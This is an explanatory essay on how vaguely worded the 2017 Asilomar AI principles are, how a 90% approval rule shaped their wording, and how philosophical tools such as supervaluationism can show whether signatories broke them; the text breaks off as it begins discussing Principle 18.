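# Vague AI principles and how to judge whether signatories kept them

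## The 2017 Asilomar principles and the problem of checking them

The Asilomar principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, drew them up with the participants of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Several thousand people have signed them, including some who run or have run leading AI laboratories.

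Most of the 23 principles set out broad aims, such as sharing the benefits of AI widely. Two bear more directly on how developers behave when they compete. Principle 5, on race avoidance, is meant to keep developers from cutting corners on safety. Principle 22, on self-improvement, requires "strict" measures for AI that improves or copies itself. To judge whether a signatory has kept to these two, someone would need to know what counts as cutting a corner and how strict a measure has to be, and the principles don't specify either.

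### The conference

The Future of Life Institute had held an earlier meeting in Puerto Rico, which led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. Its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described Asilomar as the next step. When the principles appeared, GeekWire noted that Asilomar had also hosted a famous 1975 meeting on the limits of biotechnology.

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme and the guest list. A workshop for researchers with grants from the Institute came first, and the main conference ran from the evening of January 5 to midday on January 8. Well over a hundred people attended, including Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman from DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, then little more than a year old. The panellists included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng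 of Baidu, economists, lawyers, philosophers, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Elon Musk, who was also a sponsor.

When interpreting Principle 22, it matters that the people who approved it were writing rules for something that did not yet exist. One workshop panel, "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?", discussed whether an AI system that could improve itself would then advance rapidly, and "no takeoff" was evidently still a respectable answer. Conn links to videos of most of the talks and panels, but the breakout sessions, where participants argued over the principles, appear in the programme only as time slots. This leaves little evidence of what the drafters meant by a particular phrase.

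### What the 23 principles cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three headings. "Research Issues" (Principles 1 to 5) covers the goals and funding of AI research, its links with policymakers, and relations among developers. "Ethics and Values" (6 to 18) is the longest and most varied part, with topics including AI safety, data privacy, the sharing of wealth, human control over decisions, and an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23) covers much more capable future systems, catastrophic risks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

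The race avoidance principle stands in the first group. Here is the whole of it:

> Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards.

The self-improvement principle, in the last group, applies to AI systems designed to "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. In *recursive* self-improvement, a system improves itself, the better version makes further improvements, and so on. Any system the principle covers "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Only three of the 23 principles use "must", and nearly all the others use "should".

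The list doesn't define "corner-cutting" or "strict". It also has no monitor, deadline or penalty. Gizmodo reported at the time that the guidelines had no provision for enforcement or even updates, and that a developer could violate them without consequences.

### How the Institute arrived at the wording

Nobody sat down and wrote the 23 principles in one go. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes a process with several rounds:

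1. The organisers reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They boiled this down to a draft set of principles by looking for overlaps.
2. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees, asking for improvements and additions, and revised the draft substantially.
3. At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed the draft. They came back with several new principles, with better versions of old ones and, in several cases, with competing versions of the same principle.
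4. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on each version of each principle.
5. They kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants supported it.

Under that last rule a little over a tenth of the room could sink any sentence, which favours wording that hardly anyone minds.

The participants were also hard to unite. Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University who attended, described the effort to Gizmodo as setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity". He recalled a lot of talk at Asilomar about aligning AI with human values and little about what those values are.

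The organisers hoped the principles would supply material for "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals", in the Future of Life Institute's words, and did not present them as a code of conduct. At least one of them, the physicist and local organiser Anthony Aguirre, regarded loose wording as an advantage. Speaking to Gizmodo about the first principle, which calls for "beneficial intelligence", he said, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He was talking only about that principle, and it would be a stretch to apply his remark to "strict safety and control measures". Still, it is evidence against the idea that the drafters meant the list as a set of tests that a laboratory could pass or fail.

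Signatories read the same sentence in different ways. Principle 19, on "capability caution", warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an imminent danger. He thought job losses and terrorist misuse were much more urgent. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can, and to prepare for that. The Future of Life Institute printed both comments under the principle. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone accepted the wording, but weaker evidence of what they thought it committed them to.

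People outside the process also criticised the principles, and not all of them wanted looser wording. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objected that the two principles on transparency were "much too narrow". One requires that people be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and the other requires that AI used in court decisions provide an explanation a human authority can audit. Both are fairly concrete compared with the rest of the list.

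### Who signed

The Institute opened the principles to signatures, and the number grew for several years. Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300 early on, and the total is now 5,720. The State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a legislative resolution supporting the principles, divides that total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. So more than two thirds of the signatories do not work in the field the principles are meant to guide.

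Among those who do, the heads of laboratories matter most here, and it takes some care to say which of them signed. Kumar (2018), in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*, writing for the Institute itself, names these:

- Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind then and runs Google DeepMind now.
- Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who set up the AI company xAI in 2023.
- Jeff Dean, who led the Google Brain research group.
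- Yoshua Bengio, the head of a large academic laboratory in Montreal.

Kumar adds that research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles, without matching names to companies.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, both attended the Asilomar conference, but attending did not commit them to the principles. Kumar names neither man as a signatory. Kumar's list is only a selection, though, and some secondary lists include Amodei, so a missing name does not prove that someone refused to sign. A charge of breaking the principles requires evidence that the person signed them, and the Institute has confirmed that Hassabis and Musk did.

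Even when a signature is confirmed, it can be unclear who is bound. The race avoidance principle says what "teams" should do, and the self-improvement principle says what must happen to "systems" without saying who is responsible. But the signatories were individuals, and Hassabis signed without DeepMind signing as a company. It is therefore unclear whether he would have broken a commitment if a DeepMind team cut corners without his knowledge, or whether Musk's 2017 signature extends to a company he founded six years later. Common sense suggests that people who sign such a text and then run a laboratory should make some effort to ensure that the laboratory complies, but this is an inference that the signatories never put in writing.

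### Vague, ambiguous, falsifiable

People often call the principles "vague" and mean several different faults by it. It helps to keep them apart, because they need different repairs.

A word is *vague* when it has borderline cases, where competent speakers can disagree about whether it applies. If a teenager promises to be home "at a reasonable hour", nine in the evening is reasonable and four in the morning is not, but midnight is arguable, and knowing the exact time will not settle it. "Strict" is vague in the same way. People would agree on whether some measures are strict, but there is a wide range of measures on which they could disagree.

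A phrase is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct meanings and the text doesn't show which one applies. A "biweekly" meeting may take place twice a week or once every two weeks. Both meanings are clear, with no borderline cases, but the listener may not know which one the speaker meant. "Safety standards" in the race avoidance principle may be ambiguous in this way, since a standard can be a published document or a level of care.

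A *falsifiable commitment* specifies in advance some observable conduct that would break it. A teenager's promise to be home by eleven is one. If the teenager arrives at ten past, both they and their parents will agree that the promise was broken, however good the excuse. A falsifiable commitment is easy to check, but it may not require the right thing. The teenager's promise may be foolish, or less useful than a promise to be home at "a reasonable hour", which allows for a late train.

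A vague commitment can still rule some things out, though. A teenager who promised to be home at a reasonable hour and comes in at four in the morning has broken the promise, even if midnight would have been debatable. Vagueness prevents a clear verdict in the middle cases. Those may be most of the cases that come up, since few people who make a promise in public break it in the most blatant way.

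Norms may work without precise tests or punishments, and Lin made an argument of this kind to Gizmodo in 2017. The United States never joined the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, but Lin said it abided by the ban because breaking such a strong norm would have serious political and economic consequences. That seems right for landmines, but outsiders can find a mine in the ground and will agree on what it is. Global condemnation of "corner-cutting" would first require agreement that any had occurred.

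### The dispute

The best-known claim that developers have broken the principles comes from the Institute that convened the conference. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter it published in March 2023, called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quotes Principle 20, under which people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and then asserts that "this level of planning and management is not happening". It describes the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race". The Institute is well placed to make this charge, but the charge depends on a judgement about how much care would have been commensurate, which Principle 20 does not quantify.

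Defenders of the signatories can argue instead that they have kept the principles, at least in substance. They can point to the laboratories' safety teams, their tests of models before release, and their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. If these measures amount to taking safety seriously, the companies have done so. Critics will answer that the measures are too weak, and the two sides will again be disagreeing about what "strict" means.

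A third view is that the question has no answer. The organisers spoke of aspirational goals, and people can fall short of an aspiration without violating it. The wording is also so loose that a capable lawyer could make almost any conduct fit it. But if some conduct falls outside every reading that a reasonable person could defend, as coming home at four does, then the principles can be broken, and whether any signatory has broken them is a matter of evidence.

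## How a 90% approval rule shapes the wording

A 90% approval rule like the one at Asilomar is more likely to produce weak or vague commitments than demanding ones, because a small minority can block any sentence and has little reason to block a vague one.

### An invented vote

Suppose 100 people are voting on how long a developer must spend on safety tests before releasing a new AI system. Ten would reject any fixed delay. Thirty would accept a delay of up to one month, forty up to three months, and twenty up to six. Each person votes for any delay within their limit and against any longer one.

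| Proposed wording | Votes in favour | Result under a 90% rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Test for at least one month" | 90 | Passes |
| "Test for at least three months" | 60 | Fails |
| "Test for at least six months" | 20 | Fails |
| "Avoid corner-cutting on safety tests" | Up to 100 | Passes |

A three-month rule would easily win a majority vote, but it fails under the 90% rule. The longest delay that can pass is the longest one the eleventh least willing person will accept, which here is one month. If one more person refused any fixed delay, the one-month rule would get 89 votes, and no fixed delay could pass.

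"Avoid corner-cutting" doesn't have this problem because it contains no number to object to, so each voter can read their own standard into it. The ten who reject fixed delays can take it to mean testing until the developer's own engineers are satisfied, and the twenty at the other end can take it to mean six months.

Under this rule, precise wording therefore passes if it requires little, but fails if it requires a lot, even when most participants want it. Vague wording also passes, and it can sound tougher than the precise wording that passed, because "one month" sets a point at which a developer may stop and "avoid corner-cutting" doesn't.

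The disagreement returns when someone has to judge a real release. Suppose each voter counts any testing period shorter than their own limit as cutting corners. If a developer releases a system after two months of testing, 60 voters will say it cut corners and 40 will say it didn't. If it releases after two weeks, 90 will object, so the vague wording still has some force in extreme cases. But the other ten can correctly reply that they never agreed to a minimum.

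Real voters don't all follow this pattern. Some might reject a one-month rule because it is too weak. If the twenty strictest people did so, it would get only 70 votes, and "avoid corner-cutting" would be the only wording left. Others might change their minds after discussion, which is presumably why the organisers held breakout groups before the final survey.

### The evidence from Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute does not appear to have published the rejected wordings or the vote counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether "strict safety and control measures" was chosen over a more exact wording, or whether anyone proposed one. The claim that the 90% rule loosened the race avoidance and self-improvement principles is an inference from how such rules work.

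Confidentiality probably explains part of the gap. Conn says the Institute posted talks and slides only with approval because of a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). The conference also discouraged attendees from reporting who said what, so that people could speak freely. That is a sensible policy for a frank discussion, but other groups have been more open about their results. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, asked 51 experts which safety practices leading AI laboratories should adopt and published the complete answers.

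The finished text fits the theory. None of the 23 principles sets a quantity or a date, or names a body that must act. Under Principle 2, investment in AI should be "accompanied by funding" for research on its beneficial use, but that funding could be a tenth of the investment or a thousandth. Where degree matters, the drafters used words like "commensurate", "satisfactory", "unreasonably" and "strict".

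This is weak evidence, though, because lists of principles seldom contain figures, no matter who writes them. In 2017 hardly anyone could have defended a particular figure for systems that did not exist yet. A broad consensus can also be more concrete than the Asilomar list. Schuett and colleagues found overwhelming support among the experts they surveyed for risk assessments before release and third-party audits of models. An outsider could at least check whether an audit took place. Deciding how thorough it has to be is harder and probably more divisive.

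The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, described the arguments over wording in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He calls most of the proposed principles "generic platitudes" and says that participants debated them over lunch, table by table. Some people rolled their eyes and others became very emotional. His own table had a calm and useful discussion, but his girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". Alexander jokingly compared the scene to sensory deprivation, in which people with too little to perceive start to hallucinate. The invented vote likewise assumes that people read their own content into a vague sentence. His account is one man's impression, partly second-hand, and he doesn't say which principles caused the rows.

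Firmer evidence comes from people who endorsed a sentence while questioning its words. In *Patrick Lin Interview*, Conn (2017) asked the ethicist about several of the principles he had signed. Principle 21 requires efforts to reduce a risk to be "commensurate" with its expected impact. Lin wanted to know whether that meant the probability of the harm, its size, or their product. For a catastrophe that would affect everyone but is extremely unlikely, these readings could lead to very different conclusions. He was also unsure what "beneficial" meant in Principle 1, since most policies that benefit some people go against the interests of others. He signed anyway, because he thought the principles were heading in the right direction and that people could clarify them later. Of Principle 6, which says that AI systems should be safe and secure, he asked, "Who can object to the safety one?", and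 a principle that nobody can object to will meet any approval threshold.

The race avoidance principle got the same kind of support. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene described cutting corners on safety as selfishly putting a private good above the public good. John Havens of the IEEE, an engineering association, said he "couldn't agree more" with the principle. He wanted people to rethink what safety standards mean and to include the treatment of personal data. A developer that skipped a test through an honest mistake has arguably not cut a corner on Greene's account, while on Havens's, mishandling users' data might count as cutting one even if the system never physically harmed anyone. Both accounts are reasonable, and the principle is compatible with either.

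Dan Weld, the computer scientist bothered by the capability caution principle, is a less contented example. He accepted its literal meaning but rejected what he took to be its point, that superhuman AI was an imminent danger. A survey that measured only approval would record that as a yes. However, Weld was speaking as a signatory, and the Institute does not say whether he took part in the survey or how he voted, so his comment shows only how someone can endorse a text with such reservations.

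### "Serious possibility"

People who agree on a phrase may not know that they disagree about what it means. American intelligence analysts discovered this after issuing an official estimate in March 1951, which concluded that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had approved the text, what odds the board had in mind.

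In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled answering that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board the same question. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the others spread in between. The members who gave the lowest and highest answers had approved the same sentence. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether its members had spent five months seeming to agree "with no real agreement at all".

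Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart that tied phrases to numbers. "Probable" meant a chance of about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. Some analysts liked the chart, but many laughed at it. One critic compared Kent to sociologists who use artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". Kent eventually gave up on a fixed vocabulary and pestered his colleagues instead.

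Kent's board had no 90% rule, so the episode can't show what such a rule does. But it does support the least obvious step in the invented vote, that people can agree on wording without noticing that they mean different things by it. The experts on Kent's board had worked over a single short judgement on a grave matter, yet they attached very different probabilities to it without realising. The Asilomar participants had a longer list and probably less time for each sentence. Kent discovered the disagreement by asking a simple question, and there is no sign that anyone asked the Asilomar participants how strict they took "strict" to be.

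### Unanimity in California

The principles later won even higher support from politicians. In 2018 the California legislature adopted a resolution that endorsed all 23 as "guiding values" for AI development and for public policy. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and a Senate vote of 39 to 0. It gives no count for the Assembly, but according to a later committee analysis, nobody in either house voted no.

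The resolution's supporters had different hopes for it. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) quotes Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, as saying the endorsement would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. In the same article, Jessica Cussins, who led the Institute's AI policy work, says the world needs new norms to counteract "dangerous race dynamics". A state could perhaps have both, but a developer that slowed down to cooperate with its rivals would give up some of its edge. Legislators did not have to choose, because the resolution set no rule for developers.

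A nearly identical resolution followed in 2023. It passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and then stalled in a Senate committee, according to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023). *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records no organisation for or against the resolution and no cost to the state.

The same analysis lists AI bills from that session that would have created duties or offices. One would have set up a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, and another would have regulated automated decision tools. Both had stopped in appropriations committees, which examine what a bill will cost. The resolution, which required nothing of any developer or agency, won 74 votes to none. The comparison is rough, since the resolution did not have to pass a cost review and did not get through the Senate either. A bill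 requiring an inventory of the state's own high-risk systems was also still alive.

### The case for agreeing on loose words

There are still good reasons to adopt such a text. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that people with deep disagreements can live under common institutions partly because of *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which they agree on a position without having to agree on the theory behind it. Two judges can agree that a defendant should win a case even though one cares about individual rights and the other about economic efficiency. They can decide cases without first settling whose philosophy is right, and they remain free to learn from new ones.

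Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. Some people in that field worry mostly about the harm AI does now, and others about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could work together on policies both wanted without first deciding whose worry mattered more. The Asilomar list fits this description fairly well, since it covers both data privacy and superintelligence. If the participants had needed to rank those concerns, they probably wouldn't have agreed on a list.

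Even an agreement with little substance can change what people feel able to say. Slate Star Codex reports that one of the best-received talks at Asilomar was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker described a postdoc who studied the subject in secret because he feared what his professor would think, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Scott Alexander thought the conference had made it common knowledge that everyone considered such research valuable, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". His remark is a dig at the conference, but it also explains why the organisers might reasonably have wanted broad support more than precise wording, since researchers will find it easier to work on safety if they believe their colleagues take it seriously.

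A precise rule written in 2017 could also have been a bad rule. A month of tests might be far too long for a small system that sorts photographs and far too short for one that can design its own successor. A word like "strict" lets the required measures increase as systems become more capable, without another conference. Several people involved expected more detailed work to follow. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed, called the list "just a start" and "a work in progress". Gizmodo also saw the list as meant to inspire something more concrete. Lin thought norms and principles were "much better than nothing", but expected "a rough ride" if they became the main line of defence.

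This strongly supports adopting the list in 2017, but it does less to justify leaving the wording unchanged. Sunstein most admired agreements on particular outcomes. In the invented vote, the 90 people who back a one-month rule for different reasons have reached this kind of agreement. Those who back "avoid corner-cutting" share a general statement but disagree about the cases. Sunstein recognised this type as well, and noted that constitutions contain many examples. But constitutions usually come with courts that work out over the years what the general words require, and the Asilomar principles came with no equivalent.

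No second version of the list followed. The California resolution of 2023 reprinted the same 23 principles. In its analysis, the committee called the years since 2017 "several lifetimes" in technology but said the principles were as relevant as ever. They probably were, because they contain no figures that could go out of date, but that also means nobody has to revise them.

### Ninety per cent of whom?

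In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise the whole Asilomar process. They object that only people the Institute invited could attend the conference, that the public had no say in the agenda, and that the result strengthened the industry's control over its own rules. They also find the principles vague. For example, Principle 3 calls for "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers, and they ask what would make an exchange healthy, since conflict can also be useful in policymaking.

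Parts of the paper are unreliable. Blue and Hogan put attendance at more than 1,000, several times too high. They also say that much of the conference dealt with ways to get around regulation, but the sessions they quote don't support this. One was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI.

Blue and Hogan's point about who took part is sound, however, and it matters a good deal under a 90% rule, which lets about a tenth of the people present block any wording. At Asilomar, the people present included the heads of companies that the principles were supposed to restrain. In the invented vote, eleven employees of AI developers could block every fixed delay, however short, while members of the public who wanted six months of tests would have no vote. Blue and Hogan name several prominent critics of the industry who were absent from the conference, including Timnit Gebru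 and Emily Bender. Nobody can say whether their presence would have produced stricter wording. It might have made 90% agreement harder to reach and the surviving sentences even vaguer.

A closed meeting of experts can produce specific rules. In 1975, about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar to discuss the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms, and the following year the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. Blue and Hogan cite Paul Berg, an organiser, who thought the meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could deal with.

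The biologists also had a reason to compromise that the AI developers lacked. They had already agreed to halt some experiments and needed accepted safeguards before resuming them. If the 2017 participants had agreed on nothing, every AI laboratory would have carried on as before, so someone who disliked a precise limit lost nothing by voting against it.

Organisers can avoid the veto by not asking for the participants' approval. In April 2026, another conference at Asilomar discussed AI in nuclear and biological security. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that the conference secretariat adopted the principles itself, after deliberations among more than 100 experts. This leaves the drafters free to write something that a tenth of the participants would reject. But the principles carry the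 secretariat's authority, and an expert who took part has not promised to follow them.

Bill Hibbard thought the 2017 principles on transparency were too narrow. He had attended the Puerto Rico meeting in 2015 but was not invited to Asilomar, where he would have argued for making the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system public. That rule would have been much more demanding than anything on the list, and it might well have failed to win 90% approval. Hibbard refused to sign the principles without it. He wrote that unless the public could see what AI systems were for and how they worked, it would have to trust "technology elites" both to follow the principles and to "resolve their ambiguities in reasonable ways".

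## Working out what a principle requires

Outsiders need not leave it to the signatories to decide what a loosely worded principle means. They can get some way on their own by asking five questions about the text:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. How much of it is enough?
4. By when, or for how long?
5. What evidence would show whether they did it?

Some commitments settle all five questions, such as "Our company will test each new model for at least three months before release and publish the dates of the tests." Most principles leave several open. The reader then lists the admissible readings, which are the ways a competent person reading in good faith could fill the gaps, and works out what conduct each one forbids. Conduct that all of them forbid is a clear violation.

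### What a sentence rules out

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that the more a theory forbids, the more information it gives about the world. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" forbids nothing, so no weather could refute it, and it is useless as a forecast. "It will rain before noon tomorrow" forbids a dry morning. Popper called the observations that would contradict a theory its *potential falsifiers* and defined the theory's empirical content as the class of all of them.

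The idea needs a small adjustment for promises. A dry morning shows that the forecast of rain was false. But if a developer promises to test its model for three months and releases it after a week, the false statement is "the developer kept its promise". A commitment's potential falsifiers are therefore the kinds of conduct that would make that statement false.

Popper ranked one theory above another if it had all the other's potential falsifiers and more. By this standard, "test for at least three months" ranks above "test for at least one month" because it forbids every release the other does, plus a release after two months of testing. Many pairs of rules can't be ranked this way. A rule on testing time and a rule on outside audits each forbid something the other allows, since a developer can run long tests without an auditor, or hire one and finish in a week. A rule can also be precise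 but have little content, as with "test for at least one hour", which forbids almost nothing.

Decision analysts test whether a sentence forbids anything definite by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact, past, present and future, but has no judgement. An event is well defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without first asking what the words mean. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that this test "makes sure we know what we are talking about".

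Suppose someone asks the clairvoyant whether a company cut corners on safety. The clairvoyant knows which tests the company ran, which it skipped, and about every email in which an engineer asked for another week, but still can't answer until someone explains which omissions count as cutting corners.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* draws a related distinction between two kinds of borderline case. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese may be able to settle it by calculating his body mass index, so his case is borderline only relative to one method. No possible inquiry would settle an absolute borderline case. Disputes about AI companies often involve both problems. Disclosure would help outsiders who can't tell how strict a company's measures are because it keeps its tests secret, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement between people who know exactly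 what the measures are and still dispute whether "strict" applies.

Making a question pass the clairvoyant test can make it less relevant. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran into this trade-off between rigour and relevance when he ran large forecasting tournaments, and he describes it in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015). Policymakers wanted to know whether the eurozone was stable, but a tournament could only score forecasts of things like Spanish bond yields, which are weak evidence of the eurozone's stability on their own.

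People can also misread a question that passes. One tournament question was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find evidence of polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views took it to mean "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. According to Tetlock, the teams did find such evidence, though this didn't show who was responsible. Similarly, when asked whether a laboratory published its test results on time, some people will probably answer as if the question were "Is this a good laboratory?"

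### When readings disagree

Nearly every Asilomar principle would fail the clairvoyant test because its wording needs clarification. But that test is too strict for deciding whether someone can break a principle, because people can break vague promises. A teenager who promises to be home "at a reasonable hour" and comes in at four in the morning has broken the promise. Logicians have a test that allows for clear violations of vague commitments.

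Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this view *supervaluationism*. Fine illustrates vagueness with an invented word, "nice", for numbers. Every number above 15 is nice, no number below 13 is nice, and the definition doesn't cover 13, 14 or 15. However someone completes the definition, 20 will be nice and 5 won't, so "20 is nice" is true and "5 is nice" is false. Whether 14 is nice depends on how they complete it, so "14 is nice" is neither true nor false.

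The same reasoning works for conduct. Suppose a principle has *n* admissible readings, and let F₁, F₂, … Fₙ be the sets of conduct that each of them forbids. Then:

clear violations = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

A signatory can clearly violate a vague principle, but only through conduct that every admissible reading forbids. Conduct that no admissible reading forbids clearly complies, and anything else is contested. Adding a reading can shrink the set of clear violations but never enlarge it, so a wider spread of readings tends to leave fewer clear violations.

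If the admissible readings of "avoid corner-cutting on safety tests" require one, three or six months of testing, a release after two weeks fails all of them and is a clear violation. A release after two months is contested, and one after seven months clearly complies. Adding a stricter reading of twelve months would make the seven-month release contested, but it would not change which releases are clear violations, because those fail even the one-month reading.

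Adding a lenient reading does much more damage, because it reduces the number of clear violations. If one admissible reading is that a developer need only test until its own engineers are satisfied, a release after two weeks is no longer a clear violation when the engineers were satisfied with it. The only clear violations left are releases within a month that the engineers had not accepted. Most of the argument about whether someone broke a vague principle is therefore about which lenient readings should be admissible, and a signatory under criticism has an obvious motive to propose some.

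Good faith rules out a few readings of a principle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) requires a reasonable interpretation of a written rule to rely on the text, have some legal or practical support, and be free of contradiction. Relying on the text also rules out some readings that are too strict. Principle 10 says that "highly autonomous" AI systems should have goals that align with human values. Francesca Rossi, then a researcher at IBM, told the Future of Life Institute that she would also apply it to systems that assist a human who makes the final decision. This is sensible, but Rossi recognised that it was "more general than what you've written", so a purely assistive tool can't clearly violate Principle 10.

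He and colleagues also measured how often interpretations diverge. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, a list of principles the model was trained to follow. Five other language models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the rest in more than half of the cases. This happened in more than 85% of cases for two rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

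They measure disagreement by *entropy*, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of judges who gave a particular answer. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. A violation is clear when every judge answers "broken", which gives an entropy of 0. Language models are an imperfect substitute for reasonable people, because one may dissent by mistake and all five may agree because they share a bias. All five tended towards broad readings. The more useful finding is probably that disagreement usually fell when He and colleagues told every judge to use the same method of interpretation, which in effect removes readings from the list.

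A vague principle can also let us compare two developers even when it doesn't settle whether either complied. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because wherever we draw the line between the colours, the blob can't be both. Now suppose two developers are alike except that one tests for two months and the other for four. It may be contested whether either of them cut corners, but if the same minimum testing time applies to both, the four-month developer meets it whenever the two-month developer does.

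Philosophers still argue about supervaluationism. One objection is that it makes some strange sentences true. Every precise definition of "child" sets a day on which a person stops being one, so supervaluationists have to accept that there is such a day while denying that any particular day is the one. Epistemicists, who hold a rival view, think the exact day exists but nobody can know which it is. The choice between these theories matters less for judging conduct than for logic, because under either one a careful judge would decline to rule on a borderline case.

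A bigger problem is that "admissible" is itself vague. Reasonable people could disagree about whether "until the engineers are satisfied" is an admissible reading, so it will sometimes be unclear whether conduct is a clear violation. The safest accusations concern conduct that would violate the principle even on readings that seem a little too lenient.

On *subvaluationism*, the mirror image of Fine's view, a statement is true if it is true on at least one way of making it precise. By that rule, if a developer released its model after two months, it is true that the developer cut corners and also true that it didn't. A critic who calls something a violation because it fails on the critic's own reading, and a company that claims compliance on the most lenient reading, are each in effect applying the rule only to their own claim.

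### Four faults that resemble vagueness

A principle can be hard to apply even if none of its words has borderline cases. It may be ambiguous, for example, which is the easiest such fault to repair because the speaker can simply say which meaning was intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who says "child" can explain that they meant a young person and not a son or daughter, but they can't make the word mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Similarly, the Asilomar drafters could settle an ambiguity today by explaining that "safety standards" in Principle 5 meant published documents, but they would be adding a new rule if they explained that "strict" in Principle 22 meant a particular set of tests.

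Failing to specify who must act is often a more serious problem. "Superintelligence should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" does not identify who must ensure this. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 survey of ethics guidelines by researchers at ETH Zurich, recorded whom each document was addressed to. It lists "self" for the principles of the software company Sage and "unspecified" for the Asilomar principles. Sometimes common sense settles who is responsible. If a company builds a system that improves itself, nobody will seriously suggest that its customers are responsible for controlling it. But when several actors could plausibly be responsible, each can claim that the others are.

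A principle can also lack a baseline. "Tall" means little until someone adds "for an eighteenth-century Frenchman" or "for a basketball player". Principle 22 covers systems that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality", but progress that is rapid compared with most industries may be normal for AI. "Strict" needs a baseline too, since measures that are strict for a software company may be lax for a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. Naming the baseline solves this problem, but the word remains vague because there are still borderline cases, such as men who were only arguably tall for eighteenth-century France.

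The remaining fault is the use of "should" instead of "will". Nineteen of the Asilomar principles use "should", three use "must", one uses neither, and none uses "will". A clairvoyant could check "developers should test for three months" as easily as "we will test for three months". But a signatory who tests for only one month has broken a promise if they wrote "will", whereas if they wrote "should", they have only failed to do what they said developers ought to do. That is still a fair criticism, and it requires the same work to establish what the words mean.

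### An arms race that "should be avoided"

Principle 18, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided," has all of these problems. Lethal autonomous weapons can select and kill people without a human making the decision.

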